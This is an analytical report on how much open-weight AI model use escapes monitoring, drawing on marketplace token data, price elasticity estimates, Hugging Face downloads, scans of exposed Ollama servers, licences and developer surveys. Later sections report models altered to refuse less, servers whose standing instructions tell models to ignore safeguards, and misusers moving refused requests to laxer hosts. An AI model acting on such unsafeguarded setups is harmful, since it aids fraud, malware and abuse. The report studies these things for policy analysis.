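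The three launches had different effects. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 hardly changed. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook every model that Fradkin compared it with, but use of those models didn't decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly without an obvious drop in use of other models, although OpenRouter then offered only a free version with a cap on use.

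Demirer and colleagues extended the method to six releases on OpenRouter, comparing each with the five most popular models at the time for about 20 days before and after release. Use of Claude 3.5 fell by nearly as much as use of Claude 3.7 rose, and users later moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way. The full release of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a hint of wider competition, because use of DeepSeek's V3 and Claude 3.7 levelled off as use of Gemini grew, but there was no sudden change at the release date. Across these cases, improved closed models took few visible tokens from open-weight models in their first weeks.

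Open models can lose market share even if people use them as much as before. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in the open share from 45% to 25% to the popularity of xAI's models. But they also found that the release of Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's cheap, closed coding model, in August 2025 caused no immediate drop in the use of other models. Both findings can be true if the new model was used mostly for new work. For example, if open models process 45 of every 100 tokens and a new closed model adds 80 tokens, the open share falls to 25% while open models still process 45 tokens.

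Fradkin notes that the method works only if nothing else strongly affects demand at the same time as the release, and if the release does not bring people onto OpenRouter or drive them away. The second assumption is a problem for studying self-hosting, because a developer who gives up a rented GPU and starts sending requests to Gemini through OpenRouter looks the same as new demand, as does one who used to buy from Google directly. What Fradkin calls market expansion could therefore include some of the diversion from self-hosting that the access argument predicts, but token counts don't show how much.

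A new model can also draw potential customers from an existing one whose use stays level. OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day during the three months Fradkin studied, so a model with level use was losing market share, possibly partly to the new model.

### Why two estimates of price elasticity differ

The two estimates of price elasticity from OpenRouter's data seem to contradict each other. Aubakirova and colleagues compared prices and usage across models and found that usage hardly varied with price. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −1.11, which means that a 1% price cut goes with about 1.1% more tokens used.

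The first comparison is between different models, and better models usually cost more. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens, another costs $5, and both process 100 billion tokens a day. A line plotting usage against price would be flat. But the second model may have as many users as the first only because it is much better, and if its price fell to $1, it might take most of the first one's customers. The flat line combines the effects of price and quality, which move usage in opposite directions.

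Demirer and colleagues avoid this by comparing companies that host the same model. If two hosts run identical weights and one of them cuts its price on a Tuesday, any shift between them on that day has little to do with the quality of the model. They had 32,539 daily observations and added their controls in stages:

| What the estimate holds constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date, and each host's speed and text limits | −0.55 |
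| The same, plus the model | −1.08 |
| The same, plus daily changes in demand for each model and lasting differences between hosts | −1.11 |

Controlling for the model doubles the estimate, so differences in quality had been hiding about half of the response to price. The last figure has a standard error of 0.22, so values from about −0.7 to −1.5 are plausible.

The elasticity of −1.11 reflects competition between hosts. A host that cuts its price can gain customers from other hosts of the same model, while total use of the model rises by less. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market to respond substantially less. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response involves no decision by a customer.

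Neither estimate shows how many self-hosters would switch to a closed API if it were cheaper. Measuring that would require a cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in self-hosting for a one per cent change in the closed price. The marketplaces have no data on self-hosting, and closed prices rarely change. Weighted by use, hosts of open models changed their prices in 10.5% of weekly observations, while sellers of closed models did so in only 0.9%. Closed models also cost nearly the same from every seller, so Demirer and colleagues had to base their estimate on open-weight models alone.

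### The reversal in 2026

Taboga compares OpenRouter traffic in three separate weeks. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 64% of all tokens in a week of January 2025, 62% a year later, and 23% in the week of 20 July 2026.

Absolute use of the four companies' closed models grew throughout, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week in January 2026 to 13.2 trillion in July, nearly three times as much. Weekly use of all other models on the platform grew more than 15-fold, from 2.9 trillion tokens to 44.8 trillion. These other models accounted for 77% of July's tokens, but not all of them were open-weight. Taboga's remainder includes closed models from other developers, as well as open-weight models that the four companies publish themselves.

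Vercel's gateway changed at about the same time. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) gives the company's figures up to July, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports those for August.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
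| June | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| August | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put the share of tokens above 70%.

As on OpenRouter, closed models lost share in a growing market. The gateway's total volume rose 59% in July, so use of models from developers other than the four open-weight ones still rose by about 43%. Anthropic received 65% of spending and processed 30% of tokens. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of spending. Spending on OpenRouter is less concentrated. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that in November Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending on software implementation, the platform's largest category, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

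Google is the clearest case of a closed provider losing business outright. Its share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from 24% in June to 10.7% in July. After accounting for the gateway's growth, the number of Google tokens fell by nearly 30%. Vercel says that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, mainly in personal assistants and other consumer products. These customers switched from one company's API to another's, and nothing suggests that they began running models themselves.

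The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July, mainly because customers chose cheaper models. If they had kept June's mix of models, the average would have stayed almost level, since providers were not cutting prices much. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both months, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix. That is far more switching than the Azure records would suggest, perhaps because changing models on the gateway takes one line of code.

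Some of the movement was towards cheap closed models. OpenAI's volume also grew in July, and 85% of the increase went to GPT-5-Nano, the least expensive model in its family. Fortune (2026) describes a similar trend among American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Frontier models fell from about 53% of these businesses' use in early August to 45% by September, and the price the businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68. Businesses may have replaced frontier models with small closed ones, so the Ramp figures don't show how much use moved to open-weight models.

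Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) records growth from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over the same period, the share from agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, rose from 19% to 79%. An agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times, so one developer running agents on a cheap model can use more tokens than many people typing questions into an expensive one. In June, open-weight models had 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and under 4% of the spending, but according to Vercel, only about one in eight enterprise customers had one in production.

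A single model can also change the totals. In the week to 22 November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 65.1 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* list it at 77.8 trillion in early December, down 28% from the week before. That drop of roughly 30 trillion tokens is about four times what the whole platform processed in a week in January.

### Better open models as a rival explanation

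Providers of closed models changed their terms and withdrew some offers in 2026, but open-weight models were improving in the same months, so worse access may not explain all of the shift. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 became available on 16 June, four days after an export-control order took Claude Fable 5 offline. GLM 5.2's daily traffic on Vercel's gateway grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. The loss of Fable 5 may have contributed to that growth, but GLM 5.2 was also a good new model at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

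Taboga reports that GLM 5.2 was only about five points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, tying Claude Opus 4.8 for third place behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. This compares countries rather than open and closed models, but it is relevant because the open-weight models that gained the most traffic are Chinese.

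Spending on Vercel's gateway fits this explanation. Open-weight models took under 4% of spending while they were mainly cheap substitutes, and more than 90% of July's increase went to Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel calls GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of work that closed models used to do. It also describes the demand for Kimi K3 as new rather than diverted. Its evidence is that use of older Kimi models barely fell, which doesn't show whether K3's customers came from Claude.

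Capability explains less of the growth in tokens. The most popular model on the gateway in July was DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which processed nearly a fifth of all tokens at about a sixteenth of the average price. Most work doesn't need the best model, and customers did not choose V4 Flash for being the best. Demirer and colleagues found that the median token on OpenRouter in December 2025 came from a model scoring 0.44 on their version of the index, while the top model scored over 0.7. An open-weight model can therefore win a large share of tokens by becoming good enough for routine work, even if it remains as far behind the frontier as before.

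If quality and price drove most of the shift, better access terms would have done little to prevent it. Better open models also make self-hosting more attractive, but the largest ones are hard to self-host. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1, and few of the customers who send it requests could run it themselves.

### Switches that the marketplaces cannot record

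The open-weight share on a marketplace and the amount of unmonitored use can move in opposite directions. The table lists five switches that a user might make. "Own machines" includes rented GPUs that the user controls. Hosted models, both closed and open-weight, are on the marketplace.

| From | To | Open-weight share on the marketplace | Unmonitored use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Hosted open-weight model | Rises | No change |
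| Closed model | Own machines | Rises | Rises |
| Own machines | Hosted open-weight model | Rises | Falls |
| Own machines | Closed model | Falls | Falls |
| Hosted open-weight model | Own machines | Falls | Rises |

The open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 36% to 56% in a single month, which is consistent with unmonitored use rising, falling or staying the same. If a firm moves from Claude to open-weight models on its own servers, the share rises because the firm's closed-model tokens leave the total, and unmonitored use increases. The share also rises if a firm gives up its own servers and buys DeepSeek's models through the gateway, but this reduces unmonitored use.

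The data are more useful for showing how much competition closed providers face. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies selling inference on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. Most of the newcomers hosted open-weight models, and each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models had at least ten hosts. These hosts compete with closed providers for any self-hoster who wants to save money, and the closed providers' lead in capability was shrinking in 2026.

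## How much open-weight use is self-hosted, and for what

Marketplaces record only the requests that pass through them, so researchers look elsewhere for evidence of self-hosting, mainly in downloads of model weights and in servers that anyone on the internet can query. This evidence shows that self-hosting is common, but not what share of open-weight use it makes up.

### Downloads

Most people who want open weights get them from Hugging Face, a website that stores models and counts their downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there. Their cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of those downloads, which suggests local use, since many of them can run on a good personal computer. Aubakirova and colleagues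 point out that people self-host small models more than any others, so total use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell.

Download counts, however, don't show how many people use a model or how many working copies exist. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, usually a short configuration file, even if the request only asks for information about the file and doesn't transfer it. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the figures include repeat requests from the same user. A company whose test system fetches a model every time an engineer changes some code can therefore add hundreds of downloads a day. Lambert and Brand warn that such automated requests inflate the numbers most for small models, so some apparent local use may be software testing.

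A model's download count can far exceed its number of users, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows. The model has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of ten H100 data-centre GPUs. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review of the release by an Italian IT company, recorded 94,403 downloads on 2 September 2026, eight days after Z.ai published the weights. A Hugging Face snapshot from later that month showed 442,064, far more than the number of people who could have obtained ten such GPUs in that time.

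Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and run it on a thousand machines. Hosting companies download weights too, so the counts don't separate self-hosting from use through hosted services. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports few reliable sources on the use of open models and describes filtered Hugging Face downloads as the best of them. These counts are probably good enough for comparing the popularity of two models, but they don't show where anyone runs either one.

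Lambert and Brand found that Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, led by a wide margin in downloads, while DeepSeek's large models led among open models on OpenRouter. People may be running small Qwen models at home and buying access to large DeepSeek ones. But automated tests would produce much the same pattern, because engineers prefer to test with small models. The public download counts don't show how many different users download a model. Hugging Face sells its largest customers logs that separate the types of request and give each user an anonymous code, so a company like Alibaba could work this out for its own models.

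### Servers that answer strangers

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own machine. By default it accepts requests only from that machine, but a common installation method and the instructions in many tutorials open it to the network without a password. Anyone who scans every address on the internet can find these open servers and list the models on them.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 16,059 on the last day. The daily count rose from 10,473 to a peak of 16,821 in April, fell to about 11,500 in July and then recovered.

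The yearly totals are much larger than the daily figure because many addresses appear only briefly. Half appeared on five days or fewer, and about a quarter on a single day. A server that restarts in the cloud can get a new address and be counted twice. SentinelLABS likewise found that 13% of the servers it observed, about 23,000, produced nearly 76% of all sightings. The daily figure therefore better indicates how many servers are exposed at one time.

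The scans by Xu and colleagues still greatly undercount self-hosting. They miss machines behind firewalls and home routers, servers that require a password through a separate gateway, servers on newer-style internet addresses (IPv6), and servers that don't use Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel on which a program listens. Only the last of these gaps can be roughly corrected. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reported about 10,600 exposed servers from an earlier scan of every port, with more than a quarter of them away from the usual one. If that proportion still held in February 2026, the count of 16,059 would rise to about 21,400. There is no similar correction for firewalls, which probably hide far more servers. Xu and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other serving programs, such as vLLM.

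The servers that scans find are an unrepresentative sample, because most are visible through their operators' carelessness. Of the addresses running a version of Ollama with one of five known security flaws, at most 2.9% upgraded to a safe version during the study. The model that appeared most often has only 135 million parameters, too few for most serious work. A bank that self-hosts to protect its files would keep its server behind a firewall, so the scans provide the least information about the users whom better privacy terms might attract.

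The two studies also differ on where the servers are. In the year of daily scans, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of sightings. SentinelLABS found 56% of the servers it counted on fixed telecom networks, including home internet connections, though under a second classification 32% were on the largest clouds and 32% on telecom and residential networks. Part of the difference arises because the daily scans counted sightings, while SentinelLABS counted servers. Home machines tend to disappear sooner, so each is sighted fewer times. Location matters because a cloud company can shut down a server on its own machines, while no outside company can do that to a computer in someone's house.

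Exposed servers also give unmonitored access to people who have not downloaded a model, at a price no closed provider can match. SentinelLABS warns that a criminal can send bulk work, such as writing phishing emails, to a stranger's machine while the owner pays for the electricity.

### Why there is no reliable range

Researchers can use a survey to ask organisations where their models run, which they cannot do with a scan. But surveys usually count organisations, so a firm that tried one model on a laptop counts the same as a firm that processes billions of tokens. The answers can also be ambiguous, since "in our cloud" might mean a rented GPU, which is self-hosting, or Amazon's Bedrock, which is a hosted service.

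Hardware data have a different weakness. GPU rental prices don't show what the GPUs run, and even a full count of machines would reveal little about the amount of use, because machines vary widely in how many tokens they process. By OpenRouter's own count, its traffic had reached 250 trillion tokens a week by late November 2026, or about 36 trillion a day. That much could be processed by 46,000 fully loaded H100s at the speed SemiAnalysis measured for gpt-oss-120b, or by 36 million personal computers handling a million tokens a day each.

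The self-hosted share also depends on whether it is measured in users or tokens. Suppose 99 people each run 10,000 tokens a day through a model on their own computers, and one company sends 99 million tokens a day to a host. Self-hosting then accounts for 99% of users and 1% of tokens. The share of users probably matters more for a policy aimed at misuse, since one person can do serious harm with few tokens, but the marketplaces count tokens.

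Any range for the self-hosted share of open-weight tokens would be too wide to be useful. If each of the 16,059 exposed servers processed a million tokens a day, their total would equal less than 0.05% of OpenRouter's traffic, so the lower bound is close to zero. Servers behind firewalls could process many times more, and neither downloads nor scans provide an upper bound.

### What hosts can see, and what licences ask of them

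Hosted use, including every open-weight token on OpenRouter and Vercel, does not count as unmonitored in this report, because the host could inspect a request and block it. Hosts differ widely in what they store and screen, so a hosted request is not necessarily checked. OpenRouter sorts about 0.25% of prompts by topic, but it does this for statistics, not to catch misuse, and only for users who agreed to it in return for a discount.

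Users can also choose among hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, observed 29 companies selling access to models in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1. They list "safety wrappers", the filters a host puts around a model, among the things that differ between hosts. Someone refused by a strict host can take the same request to a laxer one, so the strictest host's rules do little to stop a persistent misuser.

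If a host adds no filter, the model's training to refuse is the only barrier to harmful requests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and found its safeguards mixed. The safeguards allowed the model to help develop software exploits through an AI agent, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Users can therefore get help with some harmful requests from an unaltered model on someone else's server, if the host doesn't monitor requests.

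Licences do little to make hosts monitor use. The common permissive ones, MIT and Apache 2.0, don't require a host to log or screen anything. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Google and Meta both moved to Apache 2.0 in 2026, while some leading Chinese developers adopted stricter licences. Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells inference or fine-tuning with Kimi K3. MiniMax requires one from users of its M3 model above a certain revenue, and prohibits some uses.

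Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it first held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The licence released with the weights requires companies that sell access to the model to pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use if their revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works. noze notes exemptions for products that build the model into particular features and for services that merely relay requests to another host. The second exemption would presumably cover OpenRouter. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 321 billion parameters, has an MIT licence without the review condition.

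Z.ai's review applies to hosts with over $10 billion in revenue, which include the big cloud providers. These hosts need it least, since at least one of them, AWS, already has automated abuse detection. Smaller hosts are exempt, as are companies that run the model only for themselves. Z.ai could use the review to demand logging or screening, but the clause requires neither. The review might even increase unmonitored use. If a big cloud provider decides not to submit to review by a foreign competitor, a customer who wants GLM-5.3 has to use a smaller host or run the weights on a rented machine. Moonshot's condition creates a similar incentive to self-host, because it applies to companies that sell Kimi K3 as a service and not to those that run it for their own use.

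### What people use open-weight models for

On OpenRouter in mid-2025, role-play accounted for about 52% of open-weight tokens and programming for 15% to 20%, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Chinese open-weight models were used more for technical work, with 33% of their tokens going to role-play and 39% to programming and technology.

The role-play category combines games, conversations with fictional characters and adult content, so it doesn't measure demand for things that closed providers refuse. The figures come from an automatic classifier that reads up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and they cover only users who opted in. People with something to hide are presumably less likely to opt in, even for a discount.

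Aubakirova and colleagues think that open models attract role-players because they are easier to customise and often have fewer content filters. But closed models still processed about 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from around 70% in May. The open models gained share on hosted services, where a company could still see the conversation, so people who prefer open models don't necessarily prefer to self-host them.

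Local use may look quite different, but the scans show which models people install, not what they ask them. Nearly half of the servers in the SentinelLABS study advertised the ability to operate other software, and 22% could interpret images. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had standing instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number could be higher because SentinelLABS could read only the instructions that servers disclosed.

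### Models altered to refuse less

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some harmful requests, but people with the weights can undo much of that training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face that someone had altered in this way between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, many suited to ordinary computers. About 89 altered models appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after that. Taking down an original has little effect once copies exist under other accounts and on other sites.

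Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had already found 11,598 "uncensored" models by tracing how models on Hugging Face derive from one another. Their total includes compressed copies, as well as models that never had safeguards to remove. One of the latter, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads, the most of any model on their list. Many people download it because it is a base model, which developers train further to make chatbots, so its download count is almost no evidence of demand for harmful output.

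Applications are a somewhat better sign of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, that use or recommend an altered model. About 30 new projects appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. General chatbots made up 37% of the projects, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Erotic role-play or stories were the purpose of 92 projects. 10a Labs classed 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

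That 25% is a share of projects already built around altered models, so it doesn't represent open-weight users in general. A language model classified the projects, and 10a Labs didn't check its accuracy against human judgement. Many of the projects may also have hardly any users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, an average of seven per project.

Most of these projects probably run locally, if they run at all. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, a tool for running models locally. Only 77, under 5%, use either Venice.ai's hosted service or a model it commissioned. But Venice.ai sells access to altered models as well as ordinary ones, so people can pay for a hosted model that refuses less instead of running one themselves.

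### Users whom a monitored service cannot satisfy

Some people want things that a monitored closed service will not or cannot sell. Most of these demands have both lawful and harmful versions, and a provider could meet some more fully than others.

| What the user wants | Lawful reasons | Harmful reasons | What a monitored service could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that closed providers refuse | Adult fiction, authorised security testing | Malware, fraud, sexual material involving children | The lawful part, if the provider relaxes its rules |
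| Secrecy | Patient records, trade secrets | Hiding a crime from anyone who might report it | Strong confidentiality, but not freedom from all checks |
| Offline operation | Remote sites, networks cut off for security | Keeping misuse off any network | Nothing, unless the provider installs the model at the site |
| National control | Keeping public services running if a foreign supplier withdraws | Repression or attacks by a state | A service run under the country's own law |

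The best data are on disallowed content, and even those are poor. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services built on uncensored models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The operator of such a site can read what its customers write but has no interest in stopping them. A general host that sells the operator inference can cut it off, but nobody else can step in if the operator runs the model on its own machines. Lin and colleagues also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. These counts include only what a search found, so the true totals could be much larger.

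There isn't even a partial count of people who self-host models to hide a crime. Some criminals don't try to hide their use of AI. SentinelLABS notes that the leading closed providers have reported criminals and state-backed groups using the providers' platforms for spam, phishing and network intrusions. But someone who carefully misuses a model on a private server would not appear in the marketplace data or the scans, and need not post on a forum. The few visible signs, such as the 201 servers with safeguards switched off, could mean that harmful users are a small minority of self-hosters or that most harmful users are careful.

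Offline use is just as hard to observe. One download, or a copy on a disk, can supply a machine that never connects to the internet again. There is evidence that options for national control exist, but not of how many people want them. GLM-5.3's documentation explains how to run the model on Ascend processors from the Chinese company Huawei, so a user can avoid both American models and Nvidia's chips. China had 29% of the sightings of exposed Ollama servers and the United States 22%, but a server's location doesn't reveal its owner's motive.

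Closed providers probably have the most to gain among users who self-host to keep lawful work private, because providers can change what they store and who may read it. Outsiders can't tell a hospital's well-configured private server from a fraudster's, so estimates of this group's size depend largely on the reasons organisations give for self-hosting.

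## What developers and companies say

Developers and companies usually cite cost as their reason for using open-weight models, followed by privacy and the freedom to customise. The order matters because a closed provider can improve its privacy terms or fine-tuning service without giving up control of the model, but it has little chance of matching the price of a cheap open one. There is less information about self-hosting, because surveys mostly cover whether people use open models, not where the models run, and few companies that have switched say whose machines they use.

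### The Mozilla and SlashData survey

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and SlashData, a market research firm, ran the most detailed recent survey. In May 2026 they questioned 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

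Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) defines an open model as one with downloadable weights, so its figures include hosted use as well as self-hosting. SlashData's summary doesn't give the wording of the questions. Neither Mozilla nor SlashData reports how many respondents self-hosted, so the 79% figure doesn't show how much use is unmonitored.

The figure also seems to depend on who answers and how the question is worded. SlashData's *Progression of how developers engage with AI* covers a separate survey from the first quarter of 2026, limited to professional developers. Of those adding AI to applications, 67% used open models and 51% used proprietary ones. Use of proprietary models is unlikely to have risen from 51% to 71% of developers within a few months, so most of the difference probably comes from the sample or the questions. Both surveys put open models ahead. The first-quarter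 survey also shows use of proprietary models rising from 43% in late 2024, which suggests that many developers add them to the open models they already use.

More respondents used open models than closed ones, but fewer ran open models in production. Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Multiplying these rates by the shares of users gives about 40% of all respondents with an open model in production and 45% with a closed one.

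Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models was 54% at businesses with up to 50 employees and 73% at those with more than 1,000. The difference for open models was small, at 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that money and expertise can't be the main obstacle to using open models in production, since large companies have more of both. That is plausible, but large companies may also prefer closed models for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of running open ones, such as wanting a supplier they can hold liable.

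Mozilla also lists the difficulties respondents reported with open models. The ranges below exclude Oceania and Eastern Europe, whose samples Mozilla considers too small to be reliable.

| Difficulty with open models | All respondents | Range across six regions |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% | 25–29% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% | 18–39% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% | 18–31% |
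| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% | 11–30% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% | 16–31% |
| Evaluating or comparing models | 18% | 14–26% |
| Fine-tuning or customising | 18% | 11–22% |
| Integration with existing systems | 18% | 7–26% |
| Documentation or learning resources | 17% | 15–20% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% | 13–22% |
| No major difficulties | 12% | 4–21% |

Mozilla says developers in every region name the same blockers, but apart from cost, their answers differ a good deal between regions. Developers in South Asia were twice as likely as those in Greater China to mention security, privacy or compliance. Privacy's high rank among the problems with open models is odd, because people often give it as a reason for using them. A company that runs its own model keeps its data in-house but has to secure the server, while one that uses a host has to trust that host much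 as it would trust a closed provider.

### Developers who gave up open models

Mozilla compared 1,410 developers, some who still used open models and some who had stopped. The two groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had stopped mentioned operational problems more often. Their most common complaints were integration, maintenance and complexity (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*).

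The 79% who still used open models come to about 1,180 people, so probably about 230 of the 1,410 who had ever used one, or roughly one in six, had given them up. Since everyone in the survey used at least one type of model, these people must have been using only closed ones.

This is the closest any of these surveys comes to showing that people leave open models for structured access, apparently because of the work of running a model. It supports the idea that a convenient closed service reduces self-hosting. But some of the 230 may have been using a hosted open model, and their switch would then have had no effect on unmonitored use. Others could have avoided most of the work by having a company host the open model for them instead of moving to a closed provider.

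The comparison is less useful for predicting what would attract the people who stayed. They report just as much trouble with cost and compliance as those who left, so they presumably have stronger reasons to tolerate it. For example, a bank that must keep its files on its own servers will keep maintaining those servers even if the work is tedious.

### How the reasons rank

In its announcement of the survey, Mozilla says that cost and privacy are developers' top reasons for choosing a model, but gives no percentages. SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero adds that 31% prioritise licensing terms and 26% prioritise ownership, and calls this a shift towards control and away from raw capability. This is the first such survey, so there are no earlier results to show a shift. The reasons also cover the choice of any model, open or closed, so a developer who picked a small closed model because it was cheap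 would also cite cost.

An earlier survey also supports cost as a reason to use open models but gives more weight to performance. McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation questioned more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. In McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, a preview of the results, 60% of decision makers say open-source AI costs them less to implement. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* gives performance and ease of use as the main reasons users are satisfied. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since people may well choose a model for its low cost and keep it because it works. McKinsey's survey also dates from 2025, when the best open models were further behind the closed ones than they were in 2026.

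Individual developers can have other motives. Stack Overflow (2025), the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed its users and found that trust and learning were central to younger developers' use of open-source AI. Even on good terms, an API that hides how a model works is of little use to someone who wants to learn how it works.

It is harder to tell how much customisation and control lead people to choose open models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* puts control first among the causes of adoption, including the ability to audit and modify a model, and adds the balance of cost and performance. The organisation campaigns for open source, and this is its own interpretation of the market. In Mozilla's survey, 18% had difficulty fine-tuning or customising open models, so at least that many had some interest in customisation, but the figure doesn't show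 how many chose an open model for that purpose.

Cost is therefore near the top in every survey that asked about it, and privacy is close behind in the most recent one. The surveys asked different questions, so their answers don't support a finer ranking. The sponsors also have preferences. In its announcement, Mozilla urges readers to be "owners, not renters", and its foundation also helped run the McKinsey survey. Mozilla did publish the unflattering gap in production rates, but it attributes the gap to missing tools, a problem it wants people to invest in solving.

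None of these surveys tests whether people who self-host would return to a closed service if it added a particular feature. TechRadar's *OpenAI continues to dominate AI landscape among developers* reports that 60% of the 656 people building applications in a 2025 Vercel survey had changed vendors in the previous six months. But switching vendors is much easier than giving up one's own servers, and Vercel earns money from customers who want to switch. A better test would be to show self-hosters several versions of a closed service, with the price, data retention and fine-tuning options varied at random, and ask which they would buy. Even then, some would say they would buy a service but not do so.

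### Companies that have switched

Company accounts are useful because they describe what has already happened. Several of the best-known cases come from a September 2026 Financial Times article. *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (机器之心, 2026), from a Chinese technology publication, and *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (이, 2026), from a Korean business newspaper, relay that article in detail. The table combines these cases with others from sources discussed below. "Not stated" means that the published accounts don't say whose machines the model runs on.

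| Company | Reason given | Where the open-weight model runs |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T (telecoms) | Cost at high volume, with good results after tuning | Not stated |
| Tinder (dating app) | Fast-rising cost | Not stated |
| Lindy (AI start-up) | Cost | Not stated |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | Quality and cost | Not stated |
| Airbnb (holiday rentals) | Speed and cost | A service provider's machines in the US |
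| Harvey (legal AI) | Legal performance and cost, after further training | Not stated |
| Stripe (payments) | Cost | GPUs that Stripe apparently controls |
| Digital Realty (data centres) | Data sovereignty and security | Private infrastructure |

AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It does roughly 40% of its AI work with open models and plans to raise that to 70% within a year. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, says that cost is a major consideration at that volume, and that AT&T moves a task to an open model if there is no noticeable loss of accuracy. AT&T also tunes open models on its own data, and some of the tuned models match or beat closed models on particular tasks.

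If 40% of the work means 40% of the tokens, AT&T's open models process 18 billion tokens a day. At the July list price of GPT-5.6 Sol, with eight input tokens for each output token, those tokens would cost about $140,000 a day. At Clarifai's price for gpt-oss-120b, they would cost less than $3,000. Even after a 95% discount, OpenAI would still charge more than twice as much as Clarifai. AT&T also has enough work to make self-hosting economical, since 18 billion tokens a day would fully load about 23 H100s at the speed SemiAnalysis measured. But it might just as well be buying the tokens from a host, which would save about as much money and let the host see the requests.

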